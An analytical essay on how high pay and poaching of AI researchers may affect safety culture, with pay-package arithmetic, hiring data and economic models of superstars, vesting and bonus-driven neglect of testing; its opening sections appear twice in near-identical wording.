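# How bidding wars for AI researchers affect safety culture and the flow of information

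## The market for AI researchers and what is in dispute

Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for the few researchers who know how to build such models. Since the middle of 2025, the most sought-after researchers have had offers worth tens of millions of dollars, and in a few reported cases hundreds of millions. Much of the hiring is poaching, or recruiting from rivals, usually with a better offer.

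The same researchers are among the people most likely to notice that a model is unsafe, and much of the knowledge about how to make models safe is in their heads. People disagree about whether the bidding for them makes AI development more or less dangerous. High pay may keep researchers from speaking up, or it may free them from needing any particular employer. Companies may become more secretive when researchers move often, but those moves may also spread good practice between companies.

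### Who bids, and for whom

In the United States, the main bidders are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI, and start-ups founded by former employees of these companies. In China, they are ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and younger model developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Carmakers, drug companies and industrial conglomerates have joined the bidding in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

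Nobody has properly counted the researchers AI companies are competing for. In 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a recruiter guesses that about 200 people in China can lead a large pre-training run, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. A ByteDance personnel officer in the same article remembers a target list of a few hundred names. Pay has also risen for the much larger workforce around these researchers. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, and Anthropic had about 5,300 in September 2026.

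Researchers often move between AI companies, and some companies gain far more people than they lose. Fortune (2026) published figures from the data firm Zeki on how many researchers and advanced engineers each company hires for every one who leaves. At Google DeepMind, the ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. For 2025, Zeki put the ratio at 3 for Meta, 5.7 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

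In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, the Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) cites a tracker called People in AI, according to which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. That is about one hire per departure, compared with three in Zeki's data. The two trackers may well define researchers differently and cover different months, so I would not rely on any single ratio.

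## The market for AI researchers and what is in dispute

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies compete for the few researchers who know how to build such models. Since mid-2025, the most sought-after researchers have received offers worth tens of millions of dollars, and in a few reported cases hundreds of millions. Much of the hiring is poaching, which means recruiting a rival's employees, usually with a better offer.

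The same researchers are among the people most likely to notice that a model is unsafe, and much of what is known about making models safe is in their heads. People disagree about whether the bidding for them makes AI development more or less dangerous. High pay may discourage them from reporting problems, or it may make them less dependent on any one employer. Companies may become more secretive when researchers move often, though these moves may also spread good practices.

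### Who bids, and for whom

The main bidders in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, along with start-ups founded by their former employees. The main bidders in China are ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and younger model developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Carmakers, drug companies and industrial conglomerates have joined the Chinese bidding, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

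Nobody has properly counted the researchers AI companies are competing for. In 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a recruiter guesses that about 200 people in China can lead a large pre-training run, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. A ByteDance personnel officer in the same article recalls a target list of a few hundred names. Pay has risen both for this small group and for the much larger workforce around it. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, and Anthropic had about 5,300 in September 2026.

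Fortune (2026) published figures from the data firm Zeki on how many researchers and advanced engineers each company hires for every one who leaves. At Google DeepMind the ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's ratios for 2025 were 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

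Other counts differ from these. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) cites a tracker called People in AI, which found that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, a ratio of about one to one, compared with Zeki's three to one. The two trackers may well differ on who counts as a researcher and which months they cover, so no single ratio deserves much weight. The evidence for a drift towards Anthropic is stronger, because an earlier, separate dataset also shows it. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports a finding by the investment firm SignalFire that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse.

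People in AI also reports a median tenure of 0.8 years for Anthropic's researchers. This may reflect rapid hiring rather than restlessness, since the same data show the research staff growing by about 150%. If that growth took a year, at least three in five of the researchers had joined within that year, so the median would be below one year even if nobody had left.

### How a package works

In 2025, Meta was reportedly offering top researchers packages of up to $300 million over four years, typically made up of a base salary, shares and a substantial signing bonus, according to Fortune (2025).

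A signing bonus is cash for joining. It often comes with a clawback, the employer's right to take back pay already awarded, which applies if the recruit leaves early. Shares come either as options, the right to buy stock at a fixed price, or as stock units, a promise of the stock itself. Both usually vest over four years, meaning that the employee earns them gradually. An employee who leaves before then loses the unvested equity. Most technology companies also set a vesting cliff, a minimum time before any of the shares belong to the employee. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* explains that the first 25% usually vests after one year.

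A researcher who leaves a rival company forfeits unvested equity, and the new employer can make up the loss with a buy-out award. Meta's 2025 offers included such awards as well as large cash bonuses, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

A hypothetical researcher has $6 million of unvested shares at her current company. A rival offers her a $500,000 salary, a $2 million signing bonus, $20 million in shares that vest over four years with a one-year cliff, and a $6 million buy-out award in two yearly instalments. A newspaper would call this a $30 million package. If the share price stays flat, it pays out as follows, in millions of dollars.

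| Year | Salary | Signing bonus | Shares vesting | Buy-out award | Total for the year | Forfeited by leaving at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10.5 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |

If she quits after eleven months, she leaves with about $458,000 in salary and may have to repay the bonus. If the shares vested monthly with no cliff, she would also keep 11/48 of them, worth about $4.6 million. If the share price triples during the first year, the $15 million still unvested at the end of it becomes $45 million, and leaving costs her $48 million instead of $18 million. A rising share price therefore gives staff more reason to stay without the company paying them anything extra, and a rival has to offer more to hire them.

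Even after their shares vest, employees of a private company can sell them only when the company arranges a sale to investors or after it lists on a stock exchange. Meta's shares trade publicly, which gave it an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. But its grants typically depended on performance and could take longer than four years to vest, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, also from DeepLearning.AI.

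OpenAI, by contrast, cut its vesting cliff, the time new employees must work before receiving their first shares, from twelve months to six in April 2025 and dropped it that December. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reported the changes, citing the Wall Street Journal. The stated purpose was to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their jobs before their first shares arrived.

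### From Meta's offers to Anthropic's listing

AI researchers were already highly paid before Meta's campaign. In early June 2025, some at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year, according to Nolan. OpenAI had reportedly kept researchers from joining the start-up Safe Superintelligence by offering retention bonuses above $2 million and extra equity of $20 million or more. Google DeepMind was reportedly using non-compete agreements to keep some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months, while still paying them in full.

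That month Meta, whose latest models had disappointed, set up a group called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began recruiting for it personally. On 17 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. At least ten OpenAI researchers left for Meta in the following weeks, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. In July Meta hired Ruoming Pang, the head of Apple's models team, on a package reportedly worth more than $200 million over several years. OpenAI responded in August with one-time bonuses for research and engineering staff, some worth several million dollars, according to Calcalist.

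Pang left Meta for OpenAI after about seven months. Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team* relayed news of the move in February 2026. His Meta package depended on meeting milestones, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*, so he probably collected only a small part of the widely reported sum.

The next departures were from Google. On 18 June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind modern language models, announced that he was going to OpenAI. A day later John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced that he was joining Anthropic. *三天内连失两位传奇* (钛媒体, 2026) gives these dates. Google's shares fell more than 5% on the next trading day. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026)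 attributes the fall to the departures, although markets around the world were dropping that week. In August Jeff Dean, who had been at Google since 1999, left to found a start-up, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in it (The Week, *Google*, 2026).

Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. It raised a record $81.3 billion at an offer price of $83 a share. Thousands of its employees became millionaires on paper that day. The company says it wants recruits who care more about the work than the money.

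### Buying a company to get its staff

A company can hire a start-up's founders and researchers without taking over the start-up. It pays for a licence to the start-up's technology or buys a minority stake, and the founders and the researchers it wants then resign and join it. The start-up can use the money to pay off its investors, and it carries on with the remaining staff. A takeover can wait many months for competition authorities, whereas a licence and a few job offers can take effect almost at once.

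Shazeer returned to Google through one of these deals. He had left in 2021 and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology for a reported $2.7 billion and rehired him, and he stayed for a little under two years. In 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, along with members of his team. Neither sum is a salary, since Google also received a licence and Meta a stake. 宁 warns that employees the buyer does not hire may end up with worthless options.

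### Which figures are solid

The best evidence on pay is Anthropic's share data, because a company is legally liable for what it files with the securities regulator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) summarises the final prospectus, which lists about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion in stock units. At the offer price, these total $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each current employee.

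Few employees can spend close to that. The figure is before tax and before the cost of exercising the options, which totals about $5 billion at an average of $2.91 a share. Outstanding awards can also include shares that have yet to vest. Holdings are also very uneven. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million. That would put the median employee near $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and a further 35% after the company's 2026 results, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*.

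The usual figure for OpenAI's stock pay in 2025 is an average of $1.5 million per employee, which Fortune (2026) took from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI reportedly expected to spend $6 billion on stock pay that year, which also averages $1.5 million across 4,000 people, but both figures come from the same newspaper.

Meta's offers are less clear. Shibu (2025), in *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*, reported that Andrew Bosworth rebutted Altman's claim at a staff meeting, but Bosworth mainly disputed the word "bonus". He told employees that some leadership hires had been offered $100 million as total compensation. Meta's spokesman flatly denied Wired's figure of $300 million over four years. Both sides had a reason to shade the numbers. Altman could present the staff who stayed as people money could not buy, and Meta had thousands of existing employees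 who might ask for the same pay. It seems safe to believe that a handful of people had offers of around $100 million or more, but what any of them actually received is uncertain.

Figures for pay in China come largely from recruiters, who have an interest in reporting high ones. ChinaTechNews puts the top of the market at 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year, while 智能涌现 reports that a few people at each company earn more than 100 million yuan. The least reliable figure comes from the investor Jason Calacanis, who said on a podcast that a new computer science graduate had been offered $40 million in shares over four years. 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026) relayed the remark, but no company has confirmed the offer.

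### Safety culture, and the three questions

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced it in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. In 1991 the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that, ahead of everything else, "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance". For an AI company, it means the shared habits that determine whether people notice safety problems, report them and act on them when doing so takes time or money.

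The panel at first mainly blamed Chernobyl's operators. Its revised report of 1992 spread the blame across the whole Soviet nuclear system, partly because information had not been passed on. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had found in 1983 that lowering the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous this was. So a safety culture can fail when people keep quiet inside an organisation, and also when one organisation's knowledge of a danger does not reach people elsewhere who need it.

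The standard vocabulary for the first kind of failure comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two responses to an organisation that is going wrong, which are voice (complaining in the hope of changing it) and exit (leaving). A complaint carries more weight from someone who could plausibly leave, but if leaving is easy, the people who care most may go before they have changed anything by complaining. Much depends on a person's outside option, the best job or income they could have if they left, and the bidding war has made that option extraordinarily good for some.

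Tacit knowledge is the useful idea for understanding the second. It is know-how that people learn by doing, that is hard to write down and that spreads mainly when they move. The philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term and summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". Chinese researchers speak of a model's "recipe", meaning its size, its mix of data and the many small tricks of training. A rival that hires the people who developed the recipe gets much of it. Safety know-how, which covers how to test models, make them behave as intended, monitor them and handle their failures, is presumably also partly tacit.

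Three questions are in dispute. The first is whether researchers speak up less because they have millions in unvested shares to lose, or more because several other companies would readily hire them. The second is whether companies hide more of their work, from each other and from the public, when any employee may soon join a rival. The third is whether researchers who move spread what they know about safety, or mainly help rivals learn to build stronger models faster.

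## Why a few researchers command such pay

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen explained why a few performers earn fortunes while others who are nearly as good earn little. This happens when customers do not accept several mediocre performances in place of one excellent one, and when the performer can serve a huge audience with about the same effort as a small one. A surgeon meets only the first condition, because each operation helps one patient. A singer who makes recordings meets both, so she can take nearly the whole market if most listeners slightly prefer her to the next singer.

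AI research seems to meet both conditions too. Once someone finds a better way to train a model, it works on every chip the company runs and benefits every user, with no further effort from the finder. Ten adequate researchers may never find what one very good researcher finds, a property economists call indivisibility. Autor (2026) notes in the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities* that wages need not be proportional to skill where employers cannot combine many workers into one "super-worker".

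Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, argues that successful artists are often no more talented than obscure ones. If the same is true of AI researchers, a famous researcher's pay might partly reflect fame, which could still be worth paying for if it attracts investors and other recruits.

### The pay equation

The best-known mathematical version of Rosen's idea is about chief executives. Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, assume that a better executive raises a company's value by a certain percentage, so the same skill produces more money at a larger company. Larger companies therefore outbid smaller ones, and the best executive ends up at the largest company, the second best at the second largest, and so on down. At each rank, the extra pay for a slightly better executive equals the extra value that she would create there. Adding up these steps from the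 bottom of the ranking gives the pay at any rank:

w(n) = D × S(n₀)^(β/α) × S(n)^(γ − β/α)

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| n | Rank of the executive and of the company, with 1 the best and the largest | |
| w(n) | Yearly pay of the executive ranked n | |
| S(n) | Size of the company ranked n, measured as the market value of its shares plus its debt | |
| n₀ | Rank of a reference company that stands for the market as a whole | 250 |
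| α | How steeply company size falls with rank | About 1, so the tenth-largest company is a tenth the size of the largest |
| γ | How an executive's effect grows with company size | About 1, so the same talent adds the same percentage everywhere |
| β | How evenly talent is spread near the top (a higher value means more evenly) | About 2/3 |
| D | A constant that combines the strength of talent's effect with the talent gaps around the reference rank | Set from pay data |

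With these estimates, pay is proportional to S(n₀)^(2/3) × S(n)^(1/3). In any one year, a company eight times the size of another pays its chief executive twice as much. But if every company becomes eight times as large, every chief executive's pay rises eightfold, because rival bidders also have more at stake.

The differences in talent behind these sums are tiny. In 2004 the reference company was worth $25 billion and the reference pay was $8.34 million. Replacing that company's chief executive with the best one in the economy for a year, at the same salary, would have raised its value by about 0.016%, or roughly $4 million. But the best executive would have earned about 6.3 times as much, or about $44 million more, so the company was right not to bid. At a company 250 times as large, the same difference in talent would be worth about $1 billion.

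Gabaix and Landier inferred the 0.016% gap in talent from pay rather than measuring talent. They assumed that companies bid rationally, so the figure is the gap that would justify the salaries. It reflects talent as the market perceives it, and they expect the true gap to be larger.

The link between pay and company size has held up fairly well since. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that company values fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009 while executive pay fell by 28%, and that over the next two years values rose by 19% and pay by 22%. The model fails for the period between 1936 and 1970, when American executive pay hardly changed. One explanation Gabaix and Landier offer is that companies then groomed their own chief executives instead of poaching them. If so, enormous pay requires both large stakes and companies that are willing to hire from each other.

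Chief executives can influence the boards that set their salaries, which is a common objection to this account of executive pay. The objection is much weaker for researchers, who mostly have no such influence.

### The same arithmetic for a researcher

For a researcher, the computing budget takes the place of company size. In an illustrative example, companies A, B and C spend $20 billion, $10 billion and $1 billion a year on computing. One researcher can make that computing 1% more productive, and another can make it 0.9% more productive. The difference between them is worth $20 million a year to A, $10 million to B and $1 million to C. To hire the better researcher, A has to pay a little over $10 million more than the other one earns, because B would pay up to $10 million more. If all three budgets grow fivefold, the premium rises to a little over $50 million, even though the researchers'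 abilities haven't changed.

In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg argued that high pay for the best researchers was "still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres, according to The Information. Siegler, a technology commentator, quotes him as saying in the same interview that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing should do whatever it takes to get the "50 or 70" top researchers it needs.

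The example assumes that A can tell a 1% researcher from a 0.9% researcher before hiring either, which seems doubtful. It also assumes that the improvement stays inside A. If B learns of it within months, A has paid for an advantage that it soon shares.

A few generous bidders can also raise pay at every company. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if 10% of companies decide to pay twice as much as others of their size, pay at all companies roughly doubles, but if 10% decide to pay half as much, pay falls by only 9%. Generous companies have the larger effect because they take the best people from larger companies, which must then raise their own offers, while those that pay less just get a lower pick of talent. The bonuses that OpenAI gave its staff after Meta's offers in 2025 fit this pattern, though one episode cannot confirm the size of the effect.

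Paying in shares may also push researchers' pay up. Some boards have treated stock options as cheap because granting them uses no cash. If every other company underestimates the cost of options by half, a company that counts the cost correctly must still double its pay to keep its executives. AI companies pay their researchers largely in shares, so they could face the same pressure.

### Why companies bid for people already proven

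Sam Altman doubts that the talent is so rare. In August 2025 Fortune quoted him as saying that some companies had decided to chase "a few shiny names", but that many thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, could do the work. He had reason to play down the value of the people Meta was hiring from OpenAI. But if he is even roughly right, it is odd that companies do not hire lesser-known people instead.

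*Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö 2009) explains why companies might be reluctant to try out newcomers. In his model, nobody knows how good a newcomer is until she has done the job, and then every employer in the industry knows. Workers cannot commit to one employer for years, and they cannot afford to pay an employer for the chance to prove themselves. A company that hires newcomers therefore bears the cost of those who fail, while its rivals bid away those who succeed.

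Suppose, using invented figures that ignore pay, that nine in ten newcomers produce $1 million a year and the tenth produces $11 million, for an average of $2 million. An experienced researcher reliably produces $3 million. A company that tries a newcomer for a year loses $1 million on average compared with hiring the experienced researcher. If she fails, the company goes back to the experienced researcher. If she succeeds, it gains $8 million a year for as long as she stays. Over nine further years, a one-in-ten chance of that gain is worth $7.2 million, far more than the trial loses, provided the company can keep her.

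But her success is public, and rivals will bid up her pay until the extra $8 million a year goes to her. The company that discovered her is left with the $1 million cost of the trial. Companies therefore do better to hire experienced researchers, which pushes up the pay of those who are only slightly better than an average newcomer, whom Terviö calls mediocrities. The true stars also earn more than they would if companies tried out more newcomers, because fewer people get the chance to become their rivals.

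Football offers some evidence for this. In *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022) used four decades of results to estimate the ability of football managers in England when a new club hired them. More than a fifth of the experienced managers hired were worse than the average recent newcomer, and about 40% fell below the standard that would make the whole workforce as good as possible in the long run. But replacing them with newcomers would have raised average ability by only 0.1 standard deviations.

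How far this applies to AI depends on how expensive a trial is and how visible its result is. A trial can be very expensive if it means giving an unproven researcher a large share of a company's chips. The company partly controls visibility. If outsiders can't tell who was responsible for an advance, they don't know whom to poach, so a company that invests in newcomers has a reason to keep its researchers' names off its work. This would also weaken the researchers' bargaining position, because their outside offers depend on other employers knowing what they can do.

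### Whether talent survives a move

A high bid makes sense only if the recruit performs as well in the new job as in the old one. Some of the best evidence comes from Wall Street, where *Institutional Investor* magazine asks fund managers each year to rank the analysts who advise them on shares. Analysts who change banks usually stay in New York and cover the same industry for the same clients, so if their performance changes, the bank is probably part of the reason.

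*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) studied 1,052 analysts at 78 American investment banks whom *Institutional Investor* magazine had ranked between 1988 and 1996. Of those who moved, 46% did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. When a bank announced that it had hired one of these analysts, its share price fell by an average of 0.74%.

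Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found in *Can They Take It With Them?* that the size and length of the fall depended on where the analyst went. Those who moved between equally capable banks did worse for two years and then recovered. Those who moved to a better bank, or who brought colleagues with them, showed no significant decline. Analysts who went to weaker banks or moved alone did worst. According to Groysberg and colleagues, 57% of moves were between banks of similar capability, 18% were to stronger banks and about a quarter were to weaker ones. The five-year decline in the average therefore probably comes mainly from the moves to weaker banks, and the article overstates in calling the fall "more or less permanent" for most of the analysts who moved.

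The interviews suggest why a move hurts performance. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill would have got in under an hour. New colleagues often resented the star's pay and withheld their help. Women, however, often did as well after a move as before. *Transferable skills?* (Groysberg, 2011) attributes this to women relying less on networks inside the bank and choosing new employers more carefully.

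The rankings are an imperfect measure because they are based on votes by clients, who also judge analysts on accessibility and service. A star might fall in the rankings simply because clients see less of her while she settles in at a new firm. Some analysts may also have moved just after an unusually good year that they would not have repeated anywhere.

For AI researchers, the closest comparison is with analysts who moved between equally capable banks. If researchers also need two years to recover their performance, many will be considering their next offer before their new employer has had their best work. Ruoming Pang stayed at Meta for about seven months. About 36% of the star analysts left the bank that had hired them within three years, and another 29% left in the next two years.

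The finding about better banks helps to explain why companies offer researchers computing power as well as money. Zuckerberg implied in the same interview that Meta could give each researcher more computing power than its rivals could. A researcher who moves to a company with more chips may lose nothing by moving, like the analysts who went to better banks. Hiring several members of a team at once should also help, which is one attraction of deals in which a large company hires a start-up's founders and researchers together.

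In research summarised by IESE Business School, Fabrizio Ferraro and Matteo Prato found that hiring a star analyst did not, on balance, help a firm's existing analysts. They argued that the newcomer can draw resources away from colleagues.

### Three things a bid can buy

Much of this evidence is about the work a recruit will do. But a company that poaches a researcher may also be paying for what she knows about a rival's methods, and for the damage her departure does to the rival.

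One way to separate the three is to ask how the offer would change if her circumstances were different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would pay $12 million for an equally able researcher from a university, $20 million for one who comes straight from a rival but would otherwise retire, and $30 million for one who would otherwise stay at the rival. Then $12 million of the final bid pays for talent, $8 million for the rival's knowledge and $10 million for denying her to the rival.

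AI companies do not publish how much of a recruit's pay is for talent and how much is for knowledge from a previous employer, but the form of the pay gives some clues. Shares that vest over four years, or bonuses that depend on milestones, suggest that the company mainly wants future work, because a recruit who handed over what she knew and then left would forfeit most of them. A large cash payment on arrival is harder to interpret, since it could be for knowledge that will soon be out of date or merely a buy-out award, which replaces pay forfeited by leaving the previous employer. Because long-vesting shares make up so much of the typical package, talent probably accounts for most of the total, although even a small fraction of a very large package could pay for a lot of knowledge.

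A company losing researchers may have different reasons for secrecy, or none, depending on what its rivals are paying for. If they are paying for talent, hiding technical methods does little to keep staff. Better pay and more computing power would do more, and so might keeping quiet about who did what.

If rivals hire researchers for what they know, secrecy becomes much more attractive. A company can divide up its work so that each researcher knows only part of the method, or it can pay people who leave to stay out of the industry until their knowledge is out of date, as Google DeepMind reportedly has. It could also publish the method so that rivals wouldn't need to hire anyone to learn it, but then it would lose its advantage.

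Acquiring a competitor's knowledge seems to have been a weak motive for hiring in banking. *Can They Take It With Them?* found that a bank's share price fell most when it hired a star from a more capable competitor. Investors should have welcomed those hires most if recruits brought valuable methods with them. But a stock analyst's reports go out to clients, whereas much of what an AI researcher knows has never been shared outside the company, so the banking result is a poor guide to AI hiring.

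Hiring someone to deprive a rival of them is worthwhile only if few companies are competing and the person is hard to replace. If there are only two companies, whatever one loses helps the other, but if there are ten, the bidder pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with eight others. A company that fears this kind of raid should make sure that several people understand each important piece of work, so that no single departure can stop it. To keep its methods secret, however, it would limit how many people understand them. A company that faces both threats has to choose which to guard against, and the choice affects how many of its staff could notice that something is unsafe.

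## The view that high pay and poaching weaken safety culture

People who think the bidding war is bad for safety tend to combine several claims. They say that unvested shares make it expensive to object, that high pay attracts people who care less about safety, and that researchers who change jobs often are gone before anyone finds their mistakes. These claims need different evidence, and any one of them could be false while the others are true.

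### What it costs to object

The argument about shares has four premises.

1. Much of a researcher's wealth is in her employer's shares, and she loses the unvested part if she resigns or the company dismisses her.
2. A serious objection makes dismissal or resignation more likely. If the company acts on the objection, for instance by delaying a release, its shares may also fall.
3. Researchers weigh these losses, perhaps without noticing, when they decide whether a worrying result is worth reporting.
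4. The bidding war makes the losses larger.

If all four hold, the people who know most about a model have the most to lose by questioning it.

The second premise involves two separate costs of complaining. The hypothetical researcher with the $30 million package would forfeit $18 million by leaving at the end of her first year. If complaining raises her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, it costs her $900,000 on average. That cost shrinks as her shares vest, and it is much smaller if a rival would replace what she forfeits. But if her complaint delays a release and the share price falls by 10%, she loses $2 million on her $20 million in shares, even if her managers welcome the complaint. Vesting does not reduce this second cost, which she faces until she sells the shares.

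Nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether a model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in equity. Adam Scholl expects that equity to lose value if the company stops building and releasing models (*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, 2024). Equity pay is likely to grow. OpenAI has told investors that it expects its stock pay to rise by about $3 billion a year through 2030, according to TechSpot.

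Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He offered this as a reason to believe him: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he kept a financial interest in the industry. Axios adds that others who resigned over safety had worked for years first and had presumably vested. That pattern would be expected if unvested shares discourage people from resigning, but also if people simply need years inside a company to become alarmed.

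Coxon's case also raises an objection to paying safety staff in cash, because people without equity cannot prove their sincerity by giving it up. Cash would also do little to help if the real problem is that managers ignore warnings.

A more basic objection is that shareholders do not want accidents. A researcher with $20 million in shares has a strong reason to stop a release that would ruin the company. This applies to harms that would lower the share price before she can sell, but much less to harms that fall on outsiders or appear years later. The incentive is also too weak for a very large disaster, because she can lose no more than the value of her shares.

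The argument would be much weaker if researchers with large unvested holdings raised concerns as often as similar colleagues with small ones, or if complaints did not become more frequent after vesting dates. It would also be weaker if evaluators with cash salaries and evaluators with equity reached the same conclusions about the same models.

### Whom the money attracts

The claim about recruits is that high pay changes who joins a company. People differ in how much they care about safety and about money, and a big pay rise does more to attract those who care about money. If the company cannot tell candidates' motives apart, it ends up with fewer people who will do careful work that nobody rewards.

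Suppose a laboratory has 100 jobs. At $1 million a year, only 60 people apply, all committed to safety. At $5 million, another 140 people apply, equally skilled but indifferent to safety. If the laboratory then picks at random, it fills every job but hires only about 30 committed people, half as many as before. If it can identify motives in interviews, it can hire all 60 and fill the other jobs from the rest, so higher pay does not reduce the number of committed people it hires.

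The example assumes that people who want more money tend to care less about safety. That could easily be wrong, since some people want a fortune to give it away. It also assumes that only one laboratory raises its pay. If all of them pay $5 million, candidates may choose between them on grounds other than money. Fortune (2024) suggested that a record on safety might become an advantage in recruiting, after the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI to do much the same job at Anthropic. High pay across the industry could therefore bring in more people who are indifferent to safety, while those committed to it gather at one or two companies.

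Economic theory gives this argument less support than one might expect. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) analyses a market in which workers are equally talented but differ in how much they care about unrewarded work. Competition between employers does no harm in this market. Companies have no reason to distort their contracts to attract the conscientious workers, so each worker gets the bonus that suits her. The paper's conclusion raises the possibility that people who work mainly for money could displace the others inside some firms, but leaves it for later research.

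Lowering pay for safety jobs may not help, because strong researchers who care somewhat about both safety and money might take jobs making models more capable instead. One could test the underlying claim by comparing people hired into similar jobs at the same company before and after a large pay rise. The claim would be wrong if the later recruits did as much unrewarded safety work as the earlier ones and were as willing to delay a release.

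### When bonuses crowd out testing

Competition could weaken testing even if the same people stay and nobody fears for their shares. In the main model of *Bonus Culture*, each worker divides her effort between a task that her employer can measure and one that it can't. Bénabou and Tirole had mainly bankers and executives in mind, but the model applies fairly well to AI releases and careful testing. Anyone can see whether an AI system came out on time, but it is hard to tell how thoroughly someone looked for flaws.

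The researcher chooses a and b to make this sum as large as possible:

v × a + y × (θ + b) + z − (a²/2 + b²/2 + γ × a × b)

The values below are invented, with money in units of $100,000.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Effort on careful testing | The researcher's choice |
| b | Effort on releases | The researcher's choice |
| v | Satisfaction from each unit of testing | 6 |
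| θ | Talent, which adds to release output without extra effort | 0 for an ordinary researcher, 2 for a star |
| y | Bonus for each unit of release output | The company's choice |
| z | Fixed salary | The company's choice |
| γ | How much effort on one task makes the other more tiring | 0.5 |

If the bonus rate for release output is y, the researcher does best by putting a = 8 − 2y/3 units of effort into testing and b = 4y/3 − 4 into release work, so each increase of 1 in the bonus rate cuts her testing by two-thirds of a unit. Suppose the company gains 12 from each unit of either task. The bonus rate that is best for the company and the researcher together is then 6, at which she puts 4 units of effort into each task. If the company paid her the full 12 for release output, she would do no testing.

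If companies could recognise stars, competition would raise the stars' fixed salaries and leave the bonus rate at 6. In the model, companies cannot recognise them, and this changes the stars' contracts.

| | Ordinary researcher | Star whom companies recognise | Star whom companies cannot recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus rate | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Effort on testing | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Effort on releases | 4 | 4 | 8 |
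| Fixed salary | 72 | 84 | 54 |
| Total bonus | 24 | 36 | 90 |
| Total pay | 96 | 120 | 144 |
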